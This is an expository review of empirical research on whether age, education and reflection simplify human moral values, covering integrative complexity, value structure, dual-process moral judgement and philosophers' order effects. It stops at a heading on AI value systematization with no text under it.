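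In a 2011 study, Frimer, Walker and colleagues compared 25 winners of a Canadian award for volunteering with 25 people of similar backgrounds. In interviews about their lives, the volunteers expressed more of both motives and more often combined the two. The researchers concluded that this was not because the volunteers thought in a more complex way about everything. The comparison group makes this better evidence than Colby and Damon's interviews, but the study is small and cannot show which came first, because years of successful volunteering and a national award might have led the volunteers to enjoy helping.

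Merging two motives could leave a person with one basic value or two. A charity founder may want both to lead and to help, and have found work that lets her do both. Or she may want influence only because it lets her help more people, in which case helping is her one basic value and influence is a means to it. In 2012, Frimer, Walker and colleagues looked for this difference in speeches and interviews by famous leaders. Those whom experts rated as morally exemplary tended to present power and achievement as ways of helping others, while the lower-rated leaders more often presented them as ends in themselves. But public speeches are an unreliable guide to motives, because a leader who wants power for its own sake has good reason to say it is for the good of others.

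## Measures of value complexity across age and education

Frimer and Walker's volunteers show that people's motives can differ in structure even when a general measure of complexity detects no difference. Results also vary by measure. Scores on the Defining Issues Test rise with education, for example, while context variation in moral identity rises until about age 25 and then falls.

### Scoring arguments from 1 to 7

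Integrative complexity is a score for how many viewpoints a text distinguishes and how far it connects them. Trained scorers read a paragraph and give it between 1 and 7 points. Tetlock (1984), in *Cognitive Style and Political Belief Systems in the British House of Commons*, illustrates the scale with statements like these:

| Score | What the paragraph contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One way of looking at the matter | Britain has lived beyond its means and has to tighten its belt |
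| 3 | Two or more considerations, with no connection between them | The economy needs limits on wage rises, but strict limits would be political suicide |
| 5 | A connection between the considerations | The Opposition attacked the steel bill in public to please its supporters, but helped to improve it in committee because it was going to pass |
| 7 | Several connections within one framework | Welfare and private investment compete for money, and which comes first in a given year depends on the pound, trade and unemployment |

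Like hierarchical complexity, the score does not depend on what a person believes. Tetlock points out that Karl Marx and Adam Smith both wrote highly complex arguments for opposite conclusions, and that a complex position need not be correct.

A person with few basic values can still score high on integrative complexity. According to *The conceptual/integrative complexity scoring manual* (2009), a paragraph that scores 7 has a general principle that explains the specific connections between ideas. A utilitarian who explains how welfare bears on honesty, loyalty and fairness, and where each rule breaks down, could score 7. The same utilitarian would score 1 for saying only that lying is wrong because it hurts people.

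In practice, the scores mostly reflect whether people mention more than one side. A 3 is easy to reach, and *Finding uncommon ground* gives the example "The car is black, but it has a white stripe". Suedfeld, Tetlock and Streufert (1992), in *Conceptual/integrative complexity*, report that most scores on the original written test fell between 1 and 2. *Individual Mental Abilities vs. the World's Problems* adds that differentiation alone accounts for much of the relationship between integrative complexity and other measures. A difference in scores between two age groups may therefore be weak evidence of how well either group relates its values to one another.

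The evidence on age is mixed. Suedfeld and colleagues cite two studies in which complexity increased with age up to a point, and others in which older people reasoned more simply than younger ones. As Hunter and Pratt (1988) complained in *What To Teach in Moral Education*, most early research on adults' moral reasoning used students aged 18 to 25. It therefore provided little evidence about later life.

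*Four pathways in the analysis of adult development and aging* (Pratt, Diessner and colleagues, 1991) compared 64 adults aged 35 to 85. Each person discussed two dilemmas from personal life, and the researchers scored the discussions for integrative complexity, Kohlberg's moral stages and Robert Kegan's stages of ego development, among other things. People who scored high on one of these measures tended to score high on the others. The age groups did not differ on any measure, but people with more education reached higher stages. With only 64 people, a correlation with age had to reach about 0.25 to be statistically significant, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest rise or fall.

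The topic and the circumstances also affect the score. When people take the written test twice, their scores correlate at 0.8 or more if the topics come from the same area of life, but only at about 0.4 to 0.7 if they come from different areas. Suedfeld and colleagues think that time pressure, tiredness and illness probably lower scores, so an older person who seems to think more simply about morality may just have been tired. They also report that people usually score higher in writing than in speech.

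### When two important values conflict

In his value pluralism model, Tetlock proposes that people prefer the easiest way of dealing with a conflict between values. If one value matters much more to them than the other, they can play down the weaker one. If both matter a lot and about equally, they can't do this convincingly, so they have to work out how a policy affects each value and when one should give way.

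Tetlock tested the model on confidential interviews that the political scientist Robert Putnam had conducted in 1967 with members of the House of Commons. Scorers who did not know the hypotheses rated the complexity of ten paragraphs from each of 89 members. Following the psychologist Milton Rokeach, Tetlock assumed that moderate socialists valued freedom and equality about equally, that conservatives put freedom first, and that extreme socialists put equality first. As the model predicts, moderate socialists spoke in the most complex terms, followed by moderate conservatives. Extreme socialists and extreme conservatives scored lowest and did not differ significantly from each other.

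Tetlock inferred the members' values from their politics, which is the weak point of this evidence. In 1986 he published a more direct test, in which students ranked their own values and wrote about policies that set two of those values against each other. The students wrote more complex arguments when they considered both values important and ranked them close together. After Tetlock accounted for this, being liberal or conservative made little difference to how complex their arguments were.

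If the compression view is right, people who have compressed their values should therefore score lower on questions where those values used to conflict. Mara, for example, has to think hard about Jonas's dull novel because honesty and kindness both matter to her. If she came to see both as ways of doing what is best for him, she would have one conflict fewer and might explain her decision more simply. The flat scores between ages 35 and 85 neither support nor refute this prediction, because none of these studies measured how far people had compressed their values.

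A rise in integrative complexity is poor evidence that someone has acquired a new value. A student who has always cared about freedom and equality may start writing more complex essays only because equality has become almost as important to her as freedom.

### Feelings about oneself in midlife

The developmental psychologist Gisela Labouvie-Vief scored how people describe themselves and their emotions. In a study she and her colleagues published in 1995, 149 people from early adolescence to old age wrote short accounts of who they were, and scorers placed each account on one of five levels. An invented account such as "I'm tall and I like football" would rank near the bottom. Another invented account, "I used to be proud of never needing help, until my illness showed me that I had been keeping people away," would rank near the top because it connects a trait with its history and with other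 people.

In a study that compared people from different generations, middle-aged adults wrote the most complex accounts, and the youngest and oldest wrote the simplest. Labouvie-Vief, Diehl and colleagues (2007) also followed people over time in *Six-Year Change in Affect Optimization and Affect Complexity Across the Adult Life Span*, and again found that emotional complexity increased until middle age and declined later. The midlife peak is therefore fairly well supported.

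Labouvie-Vief attributes the decline to the effort of keeping mixed feelings in mind. As this becomes harder, older people concentrate on staying content, often successfully. If she is right, people can become simpler late in life without having found anything that unites their earlier concerns. Ngo's account of value systematization attributes simpler values to reflection, and a researcher could not tell the two causes apart from falling scores alone.

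These scores may matter for moral motivation even though they do not count moral values. Someone who can describe conflicting feelings is better able to notice that she wants both to tell Jonas the truth and to spare him.

### How values fit together

Schwartz arranged his ten values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, serve similar aims, and values on opposite sides, such as power and universalism (concern for all people and for nature), tend to conflict. To check whether a group's values have this structure, researchers measure how strongly the ratings of each pair of values correlate and map the results.

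In an idealised version of the value circle, a person's rating of a value, measured from their own average, is *s* × cos *θ*, where *θ* is the angle between that value and their favourite, and *s* is how strongly they prefer the favourite. Someone whose favourite is universalism, rated 1 point above their average, would rate a neighbouring value, 36 degrees away, about 0.8 points above average, a value 90 degrees away at the average, and power, on the opposite side, 1 point below it. The direction and strength of the preference would be enough to reproduce all ten ratings. A clearer circle would therefore make a person's values easier to predict, even if they wanted ten things for their own sake.

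Döring and colleagues developed a survey in which children look at pictures of a character doing things such as helping a friend or winning a race, then sort the pictures by how important each activity is to them. In 2015 they reported that the values of about 3,000 children aged 7 to 11 in six countries already formed broadly the same pattern as adults' values.

It is less clear whether the circular structure of values becomes more distinct afterwards. Knafo-Noam and colleagues propose that values become more consistent as children mature, but Bubeck and Bilsky (2004) surveyed about 1,500 Germans aged 10 to 17 and found a well-differentiated structure even in the youngest, with little change with age.

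Some apparent differences in value structure come from how the questions are asked. Schwartz's original survey asked people to rate abstract phrases, and the circle of values did not emerge properly in some samples of people with less schooling. In 2001 he and his colleagues replaced the phrases with short descriptions of people and asked, "How much like you is this person?" The circle then appeared in such samples, including one of 13- and 14-year-old girls in Uganda. The girls evidently had organised values but lacked practice in rating abstractions.

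### Predicting one opinion from another

The strongest data for compression come from politics. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse studied what he called constraint, which is how well we can predict a person's other opinions from one of them. If people who want the government to pay for schools nearly always want it to pay for housing too, their opinions on the two issues are highly constrained.

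Converse compared candidates for the US Congress in 1958 with a sample of the public. The average association between a person's opinions on domestic issues was 0.53 among the candidates and 0.23 among the public, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. A single left-right scale therefore summarised the candidates' opinions much better than the public's.

Later research has mostly confirmed this. In *Uses and Abuses of Ideology in Political Psychology* (2020), Nathan Kalmoe found coherent and stable ideological views mainly among the most knowledgeable 20 to 30% of Americans. People who know more about politics usually have more education, but the two are not the same. Converse's candidates also had a professional interest in being consistent.

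Informed people probably don't have fewer values. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019) examined decades of surveys from the United States and Britain and found that people hold stable opinions mainly when they both know which positions go together and agree with their own party. A voter can learn from the news which positions go together without asking what unites them.

The way people combine cultural and economic views also differs from country to country. Malka, Lelkes and Soto (2019) analysed surveys from 99 countries and found that people with right-wing cultural views leaned left on economic questions more often than right. If reflection on shared human values produced the left–right divide, we would expect thoughtful people in most countries to arrive at similar combinations of views.

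Goren, Schoen and colleagues (2016), in *A Unified Theory of Value-Based Reasoning and U.S. Public Opinion*, offer a better case for general values. Political scientists had identified separate sets of political values for welfare, cultural issues and foreign policy. Goren and colleagues found it puzzling that people who avoid mental effort would master so many values, when a few general ones were supposed to guide opinions on many issues. They argue that two of Schwartz's broad groups of values guide many opinions in all three areas: self-transcendence (concern for others) and conservation (security, conformity and tradition). Even if they are right, opinions would still rest on two kinds of value, each containing several of Schwartz's original ten.

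### Harmless offences

Educated people also seem to apply fewer criteria when they decide what is morally wrong. *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (Haidt, Koller and Dias, 1993) covered 360 people, including the Pennsylvania students who tolerated the man with the dead chicken. Outside the elite universities, people's feelings about the acts in the study predicted condemnation better than their beliefs about harm did.

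The students' shorter rule depended on distinguishing acts that bother them from acts that are wrong, which many others did not do. Similarly, when Kohlberg's Richard came to value every life, he made finer distinctions and arrived at a shorter rule.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to education, since the students also came from richer families and more individualistic surroundings than the working-class adults. Growing older does not seem to have the same effect. Moral foundations questionnaires distinguish "individualizing" concerns (care and fairness) from "binding" ones (loyalty, authority and purity). If people reduced morality to harm as they aged, older adults should attach less importance to the binding concerns. In *Adult age moral foundations and moral stereotyping*, older adults rated the individualizing concerns higher than younger adults did in both experiments, and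 the binding concerns higher in one.

### Humans and other animals

Adults draw a much sharper moral distinction between humans and animals than children do. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (Wilks and Caviola, 2021), 207 American children aged 5 to 9 and 222 adults imagined two sinking boats and either chose which to save or said they couldn't decide. One boat held people and the other held dogs or pigs, in numbers from 1 to 100.

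| Choice | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| One human over one dog | 35% | 85% |
| One dog over one human | 28% | 8% |
| One human over one pig | 57% | 93% |
| One pig over one human | 18% | 3% |

When the choice was between one human and 100 dogs, 71% of the children saved the dogs and 61% of the adults saved the human.

The researchers combined each person's answers into a score, weighting choices more heavily when they involved larger numbers. Someone who saved one human over one, two or ten dogs, but saved 100 dogs over one human, would score 1 + 2 + 4.32 + 0 = 7.32, out of a possible 14.96. A score of zero meant valuing dogs and humans equally. The children averaged 0.24 and the adults 9.89, a gap of about 1.4 standard deviations.

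Children and adults gave similar ratings of how intelligent humans, dogs and pigs are and how much they can feel, so different beliefs about animals do not explain the gap. In a second experiment, 61 children and 64 adults predicted what a man who always does the right thing would choose. The gap was almost as large, which shows that the children were not simply choosing their favourites.

Researchers have since found the difference in other countries. Paruzel-Czachura and four colleagues (2024) gave 170 Polish children and 178 Polish adults a version in which a runaway train would hit either humans or animals. They used Lego figures with the children and photographs of the figures with the adults. When the choice was between one human and one dog, 58% of the children and 83% of the adults saved the human. Unlike the American children, the Polish children valued humans above dogs on average,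 but much less strongly than the Polish adults did.

*Becoming Speciesist* (Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adults care about species or about intelligence. The researchers told 122 people in the United States and 185 in Spain about a magical snowfall that had made some humans and monkeys very clever and others much less so, without changing how much pain any of them could feel. In both countries, adults favoured a clever human over an equally clever monkey much more than children did. American adults also saved the cleverer of two humans more often, while American children showed no preference. Spanish children and adults both favoured the cleverer human.

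The difference was less robust with larger numbers. When one boat held one human and the other held five monkeys, Spanish children and adults did not differ significantly, and the adults slightly favoured five clever monkeys over one clever human.

These results count against the idea that growing up means caring about wider groups, one of Ngo's examples of values becoming broader and simpler. An American child who saves 100 dogs rather than one person may be following a short rule, such as "save as many as you can". Adults have added a condition about species. Wilks and Caviola think people probably learn this condition from their society during adolescence, since children's preferences did not change significantly between ages 5 and 9.

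It is less clear whether adults also weigh more considerations. At least 24% of the American adults took both species and number into account, because they chose to save a human over one dog but not over 100. The 61% who saved a human even over 100 dogs may have considered only species. At least 43% of the children changed their answer when the number of dogs rose from 1 to 100. Many adults may therefore have added a moral distinction between species but ignored the number of dogs in this dilemma.

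### Predictable opinions and complex arguments

It is easier to predict one of a person's opinions from their others when the person is well informed than when they are less informed, but people whose values conflict give more complex arguments. A small hypothetical model shows how both can be true of the same person.

Suppose everyone agrees on how much each policy helps or harms equality (*E*) and freedom (*F*), and people differ only in the weight *w*, between 0 and 1, that they give equality. Freedom gets the remaining 1 − *w*. Each person supports a policy if *wE* + (1 − *w*)*F* is above zero.

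| Policy | Effect on equality | Effect on freedom | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth tax | +3 | −2 | People with *w* above 0.40 |
| Rent control | +2 | −2 | People with *w* above 0.50 |
| Ban on private schools | +1 | −2 | People with *w* above 0.67 |

Anyone who supports the ban will also support the other two policies, and anyone who opposes the wealth tax will oppose all three. Constraint is perfect because one number predicts every opinion, even though each opinion depends on two basic values. A woman with a weight of 0.52 finds rent control a very close decision. Tetlock's model predicts that she will write about it in complex terms, while someone with a weight of 0.95 would have little difficulty deciding.

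Suppose this woman knows little about tax and believes that a wealth tax would harm freedom by 4 points, not 2. She would oppose the tax but support rent control, a combination that nobody who knew the facts would choose. If she learned more, her opinions would become consistent and she would have more to say about each policy. *Does Political Sophistication Minimize Value Conflict?* (2017) similarly proposes that politically sophisticated people can reconcile several values and therefore hold more stable opinions.

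So when education makes people's opinions more predictable, it may have changed what they know, or how consistently they weigh their values, without reducing the number of values they hold. The evidence for each measure looks like this:

| Measure | Change with age | Change with education | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrative complexity | Mixed, with no difference found between 35 and 85 | Probably rises, judging by related measures | Weak |
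| Complexity of self and emotion | Rises until midlife, then falls | Unclear | Moderate for age |
| Clarity of Schwartz's circle | Present by about 7, with little clear change later | Little difference when questions are concrete | Good for early appearance, weak for later change |
| Attitude constraint | Unclear | Rises with political knowledge | Strong for knowledge, but weak as evidence of fewer values |
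| Condemnation of harmless offences | Unclear | Falls | Moderate, because education and class overlap |
| Priority for humans over animals | Rises between childhood and adulthood | Unclear | Good for age, but only in Western countries |

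## What reflection does to moral judgement in experiments and among philosophers

Educated people differ from others in what they know, whom they meet and how much they earn, so comparing the two groups cannot isolate the effect of reflection. Experimenters can come closer by asking some people to think harder than others about the same moral cases. If reflection compresses values, those who think harder should rely more on one principle and less on the rest.

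### Deliberation and judging by consequences

The psychologist Joshua Greene has made the best-known prediction about which principle reflection would lead people to. In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, Greene (2013) compares gut reactions to a camera's automatic settings, which are efficient but inflexible, and conscious reasoning to its manual mode. According to his dual-process theory, gut reactions typically produce deontological judgements, which are based on rules and rights, while deliberation typically produces consequentialist judgements, which are based on what has the best results. (Utilitarians are consequentialists who measure results by welfare.) In another essay, Greene suggests that deontology and consequentialism grew out of these two ways of thinking.

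The theory explains why most people would divert a runaway trolley with a switch but would not push someone into its path. Pushing provokes a strong gut reaction that deliberation rarely overrides, while flipping a switch provokes a weak one or none.

*On the Wrong Track* points out that Greene makes two claims, one about the source of deontological judgements and one about the source of consequentialist judgements, and that evidence for either need not support the other. Both claims matter to whether reflection makes moral motivation simpler, because if careful thought produces both kinds of judgement, more of it need not leave people with a single principle.

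Greene and his colleagues tested the theory in 2008 by having 82 people judge dilemmas while searching for digits. According to *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, the extra task slowed consequentialist judgements by about 0.75 seconds and did not slow deontological ones. But the task did not change which judgements people made.

In 2012 Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Greene tried to make people more reflective by giving them the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of riddles with tempting wrong answers. In one riddle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people want to say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. People who solved the riddles before judging dilemmas made more consequentialist judgements than people who judged the dilemmas first. Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues (2019), in *Bright mind, moral mind*, give the difference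 as 0.43 standard deviations in a sample of 91, which only just reached statistical significance.

Later experiments have not reproduced the result. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in a replication database, lists two failed attempts to repeat the experiment. In one of them, with 297 people, those who saw the riddles first made slightly fewer consequentialist judgements. *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)* reports that a 2019 student project also found no effect.

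Paxton and colleagues had also found that people who did well on the riddles were more consequentialist (*r* = 0.39, from 41 people). In three later samples of about 250 to 320 people each, the correlations were 0.15, 0.00 and 0.08. Bostyn and colleagues found no relationship between intelligence and consequentialist judgement in three studies with 675 people (*r* = −0.02).

Two reviews have pooled the wider evidence. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, combined 68 studies with about 14,000 participants. Researchers in these studies encouraged reflection with instructions, riddles or enforced delays, or hindered it with time pressure, memory tasks or lack of sleep. The average effect was in the direction Greene predicted but was not statistically significant. *Intuitive deontology* (2025) covered 139 studies, including unpublished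 ones, and found a significant effect with an odds ratio of 1.18, meaning that if 50% of people gave the deontological answer after deliberating, about 54% would give it when relying on intuition. The two reviews are compatible if the effect exists but is very small. Greene has since dropped the idea that the gut reaction comes first, though he still thinks different processes produce the two kinds of judgement.

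### Thinking about reasons

Someone who refuses to push a man in front of a trolley may care a great deal about the rule against killing, care little about the number of lives, or dislike intervening. Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023), in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, separated these possibilities using 12 scenarios in four versions each. The versions varied whether a moral norm forbade the action because it would harm someone or required it because it would prevent such harm. They also varied whether acting would do more good than harm overall.

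The guard in this table is an invented example. The numbers are averages from all three of Ng and colleagues' experiments, and show how many of the 12 dilemmas of each type led people to call the action acceptable.

| What a guard could do | Better consequences? | Follows the norm? | Accepted without thinking about reasons | Accepted after thinking about reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture a suspect to find a bomb | Yes | No | 4.93 | 4.71 |
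| Torture a suspect to find a stolen bicycle | No | No | 1.83 | 1.60 |
| Stop a colleague's torture that could only find a bicycle | Yes | Yes | 9.93 | 10.15 |
| Stop a colleague's torture that could find a bomb | No | Yes | 6.70 | 6.96 |

Ng and colleagues analysed such answers with the CNI model. In this model, a person chooses whatever has the better consequences with probability *C*. Otherwise, the person follows the norm with probability *N*. Someone who does neither chooses inaction with probability *I*. The chance of accepting torture to find a bomb is therefore *C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*). The chance of accepting torture to find a bicycle is only (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*), because the consequences don't favour it.

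The two formulas differ by *C*, so we can estimate *C* from the table. Without thinking about reasons, people accepted on average 4.93 dilemmas of the first type and 1.83 of the second. Dividing the difference of 3.10 by 12 gives a *C* of about 0.26. Comparing the second and fourth rows in a similar way gives *N*.

In each experiment, one group followed their gut reactions and another thought about reasons that would justify their answers, knowing that they would have to explain some of them at the end. The third experiment added a group who thought about their gut reactions without looking for reasons. This table compares the first two groups:

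| Experiment | People in the final sample | *C*: gut → reasons | *N*: gut → reasons | *I*: gut → reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, American adults online | 165 | 0.20 → 0.19 | 0.40 → 0.49 | 0.48 → 0.44 |
| 2, American students in a laboratory | 249 | 0.29 → 0.32 | 0.56 → 0.62 | 0.53 → 0.59 |
| 3, British adults online | 503 | 0.27 → 0.25 | 0.61 → 0.67 | 0.55 → 0.59 |

Thinking about reasons significantly increased sensitivity to norms (*N*) in all three experiments. It significantly increased sensitivity to consequences (*C*) only in the second, and had no consistent effect on the preference for inaction. When Ng and colleagues pooled the data from all 917 people, *N* was 0.61 for those who thought about reasons and 0.56 for those who didn't, while *C* was 0.26 in both groups.

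In the third experiment, people who thought about their gut reactions had an *N* of 0.59, no higher than people who just followed them. All three groups took about the same amount of time, so looking for reasons seems to matter more than spending extra time.

This is the opposite of what we would expect if deliberation led people to consider only consequences. But the effect is small. As the first table shows, thinking about reasons changed the number of dilemmas accepted by only about a quarter of a dilemma out of 12. The effect shrank considerably when Ng and colleagues left out five scenarios with possible flaws, although its direction stayed the same.

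Critics also dispute the model. *Consequences, norms, and inaction* argues that some of the dilemmas are ambiguous, and that a minority of participants who read them differently from the researchers could affect the conclusions. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026), in *Norm conflicts and morality*, found that people feel more conflicted about some types of dilemma than others, and they see this as a challenge to the model. They favour letting people who feel torn decline to answer.

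Other research using the model also does not show one concern displacing the other. The review *Beyond Trolleyology* concludes that more reflective people are more sensitive to both consequences and norms.

### What half a minute of thought can show

Ng and colleagues' results are evidence against one kind of compression, in which reflection leaves people caring only about consequences. They are weaker evidence on whether each person has one principle or several, because the researchers estimated *C*, *N* and *I* for whole groups. Suppose that 26% of a group always judge by consequences, 41% always follow norms and the rest go by a general preference for acting or not acting. Each member has a single principle, but the group's average answers would be the same as if everyone had a *C* of 0.26 and an *N* of 0.56. To tell the two groups apart, we would have to look at how consistently each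 person answered across the 48 dilemmas.

We also don't know why looking for reasons made people more sensitive to norms. They may have thought more carefully about what is wrong with harming someone. Or, if they expected to explain themselves, they may have preferred answers that were easy to defend. Ng and colleagues point out that people who follow moral norms make a better impression than people who maximise good outcomes.

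The experiments also gave people little time to reflect. In the third, people spent an average of about 28 seconds on each dilemma, including reading time. Nobody asked them to compare their answers or find a principle that explained them all. Mara needed to do both before she could see honesty and kindness as ways of doing what was best for Jonas. These experiments could not distinguish a person who takes months to change their mind about a moral theory from one who never will.

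### When a case contradicts a principle

A more direct test of compression is to see what people give up when a principle they accept conflicts with their verdict about a case. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, used the principle that in life-or-death situations you should always do whatever is necessary to save the most lives. Most people strongly agree with it, but almost everyone thinks it would be wrong to kill a healthy person and use the organs to save five dying patients.

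In the first experiment, 195 people judged a series of stories online. For one group, the last story was the transplant case, and for the other it was a story with no moral content. Everyone then rated their agreement with the principle on a slider without numbers, which made the exact position hard to remember. About six hours later, 67 of them rated their agreement again.

People who had read the transplant case agreed less with the principle, by 0.79 standard deviations immediately and 0.59 six hours later. The later difference suggests that they had not just been upset by the story.

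In a second experiment, some participants did not see the principle until after the delay. Those who had read about the transplant still agreed with it less than the control group did. A randomly chosen person from the control group would rate it higher than one from the transplant group about 67% of the time. Horne and colleagues conclude that people revise their principles without anyone pointing out the conflict. About two-thirds of the participants in each experiment did not return, but their first ratings did not differ significantly from those of the people who did.

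These participants kept their verdict and weakened a short, general principle. The compression view predicts that people who reflect will often keep the principle and give up the verdict, as when a utilitarian overrules an intuition about pushing someone in front of a trolley. However, Horne and colleagues did not ask what replaced the principle. One person might have added "unless you have to kill someone", which makes the rule longer. Another might have decided that what matters is respecting people, a principle that could replace several rules at once.

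Some people may not have changed their values. Horne and colleagues acknowledge that "whatever means necessary" may not have made everyone think of killing. If so, some readers learned from the story what the principle meant and realized they had never fully agreed with it. This resembles Ngo's idea that values are underdefined until a conflict exposes the gap.

### Several ways to become consistent

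Keith Holyoak and Derek Powell, who also worked on the transplant experiments, proposed a general account of this process in 2016. They argued that people reason in both directions, from principles to verdicts and from verdicts back to principles, and adjust their beliefs until they fit together. They called the account "deontological coherence" because they thought everyday moral thinking centers on rights and duties, with consequences as one consideration among others.

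A person can want her moral views to be consistent without wanting them to be simple. Someone troubled by the transplant case could become consistent in at least three ways. She could accept the killing and keep the principle, or reject the killing and qualify the principle. She could also keep both the principle and her objection to the killing by changing her mind about the facts, perhaps by deciding that patients would stop trusting hospitals and more people would die in the end. The first and third ways leave her with a simple principle that has no exceptions, though she may hold others, while the second adds an exception.

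People may also look for coherence mainly to defend what they already think. Liu, Wojcik and Ditto argue in *Moral Coherence Processes* that moral evaluations usually begin as gut reactions, and that people then choose principles to match. Ng and colleagues describe research by Stanley and others that is consistent with this. People who had already decided what to do in a dilemma rarely changed their minds after evaluating reasons for or against their choice. Reasons may have more influence before a decision than after it.

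### Philosophers and the order of cases

Professional philosophers have had years to reconcile their judgements about particular cases with their principles. If reflection produces settled principles, the order in which philosophers read familiar cases should hardly affect their answers.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that the order of cases affected philosophers' moral judgements about as much as those of two comparison groups. Participants judged several pairs of cases. In one pair, a person could save five people by flipping a switch or by pushing someone off a footbridge. In another, two people drove drunk but only one killed somebody. In a third, one person snatched a life preserver from someone who was drowning, and another declined to hand over their own.

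Both philosophers and non-philosophers were more likely to judge the switch and footbridge cases alike if they read the footbridge case first. The order also affected how many philosophers later endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which says that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect. Only someone who judges the two cases differently needs a distinction like this, so the complexity of a philosopher's moral rule may depend partly on which case they read first.

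The evidence about principles is weaker than the evidence about cases. The order of the stories affected philosophers' views on double effect and on moral luck (whether a drunk driver is more to blame if someone dies), but not their views on whether doing harm is worse than allowing it. Non-philosophers showed the reverse pattern. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, call these results tentative.

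This second paper, from 2015, reports an attempt to remove the effect. The researchers recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, including 104 professors who specialised in ethics, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. They made half of each group wait 15 seconds after each case and encouraged them to consider arguments on both sides and imagine other versions of the story. The participants also answered a version of the disease problem that Reyna studied, worded in terms of either lives saved or deaths.

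Philosophers were as susceptible as other academics to the order of the trolley cases and the wording of the disease problem. The delay did not reduce these effects, and they were no smaller among people who knew the problems well, said they already had a stable opinion, or considered themselves experts on the issues.

People can sometimes learn something from seeing cases in a different order. Someone who has just thought about pushing a man may notice that flipping a switch also kills an innocent person. But anyone who had learned all they could from the two cases should reach the same view in either order. The wording effect is easier to reconcile with expertise, at least on Reyna's view that experienced people rely more on the gist of a problem. She and her colleagues found in 2014 that intelligence analysts were more susceptible to the wording effect than college students.

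Some philosophers respond that training gives them better intuitions than other people. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post about research by Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann, calls this the expertise defence and says that later work has confirmed the order effects. Horvath and Wiegmann tested ethicists and laypeople for five well-known biases. The ethicists also showed some of these biases, but did slightly better than laypeople in some cases. So training may help a little, but not enough to support the expertise defence.

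Schwitzgebel (2015) concludes that philosophers' judgements about cases may be too unstable to build theories on. Hanson would probably agree, since he thinks noisy intuitions are a reason to prefer simple principles. But if the order in which philosophers read a few cases can also change which principles they accept, a simple principle is not necessarily more reliable than the intuitions it was meant to correct.

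### Which theories philosophers accept

Philosophers have not yet agreed on one moral theory, though reflection might lead them to the same principle in the long run even if individual judgements are unstable. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked about 1,800 philosophers for their views. About 32% accepted or leaned towards deontology, 31% consequentialism and 37% virtue ethics, which starts from what a person of good character would do. Respondents could choose more than one theory, and a sizeable minority did.

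If reflection reliably reduced people's values to concern for welfare, we would expect consequentialism to be far ahead. But these figures do not show how many basic values philosophers hold. Some deontologists try to derive every duty from a single principle, while others accept a list of several duties, like Ross's. A consequentialist may think knowledge, beauty and friendship are all good in themselves. Someone who chooses two theories may be a pluralist, or may think both lead to the same principle.

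Philosophers' answers about trolley cases are also hard to explain with a very short rule. In the same survey, 63% favoured flipping the switch and 13% opposed it, but 22% favoured pushing the man off the footbridge and 56% opposed it. Many philosophers seem to have considered the case for treating the two acts alike and rejected it.

Philosophers are not a random sample of reflective people. People who enjoy drawing distinctions may be more likely to become philosophers, and journals have good reason to publish new counterexamples to simple theories. Both could keep moral philosophy more complicated than reflection alone would make it. Still, decades of argument have not produced agreement on a single principle among people who know the arguments well.

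### Do ethicists act on their conclusions?

Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust studied whether reflection changes what ethicists do. In a survey of professors in five American states, published in 2014, 60% of ethicists said it was morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other subjects. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, a share that did not differ significantly from those of the other groups. Ethicists also did no better overall on matters such as voting, keeping in touch with their mothers and answering students' emails.

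One reply is that ethicists are experts in argument, not in moral judgement or motivation. Some evidence supports the claim about argument. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite studies in which philosophers did unusually well on the Cognitive Reflection Test and philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments better than comparison groups. A colleague can show an ethicist that an argument is invalid, but showing that a verdict about a trolley problem is wrong is much harder. Writing papers also gives ethicists little practice in comforting a friend or admitting a mistake. Dreyfus and Dreyfus would therefore not expect professional ethicists to be especially good people, so these results hardly count against their model.

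The reply is less helpful to the compression view. An ethicist who notices a conflict between two values and looks for a principle behind both is doing what should, on that view, simplify people's values. If this changes ethicists' theories but not their conduct, the compression may not extend to their motives. A defender could say that motives change more slowly than theories, or that ethicists have new motives but still give in to old habits, such as eating bacon despite caring about animals.

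Other evidence suggests that moral arguments sometimes affect what people do. When Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries, they again found that ethicists behaved no better on most issues. But this time ethicists disapproved more strongly of eating meat and reported eating less of it.

Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer tested the effect of argument more directly in 2020. They had some university students read and discuss an article about the ethics of eating meat, and others an article about giving to charity. Among students whose campus food receipts they could trace, the share of larger purchases that included meat fell from 52% to 45% in the first group and stayed at 52% in the second. It is not clear which part of the class caused the drop. Students who bought less meat may have broadened their values by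 extending an existing concern about suffering, or they may have added a rule about food and left the rest of their morality unchanged.

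## What the human evidence suggests about AI value systematization

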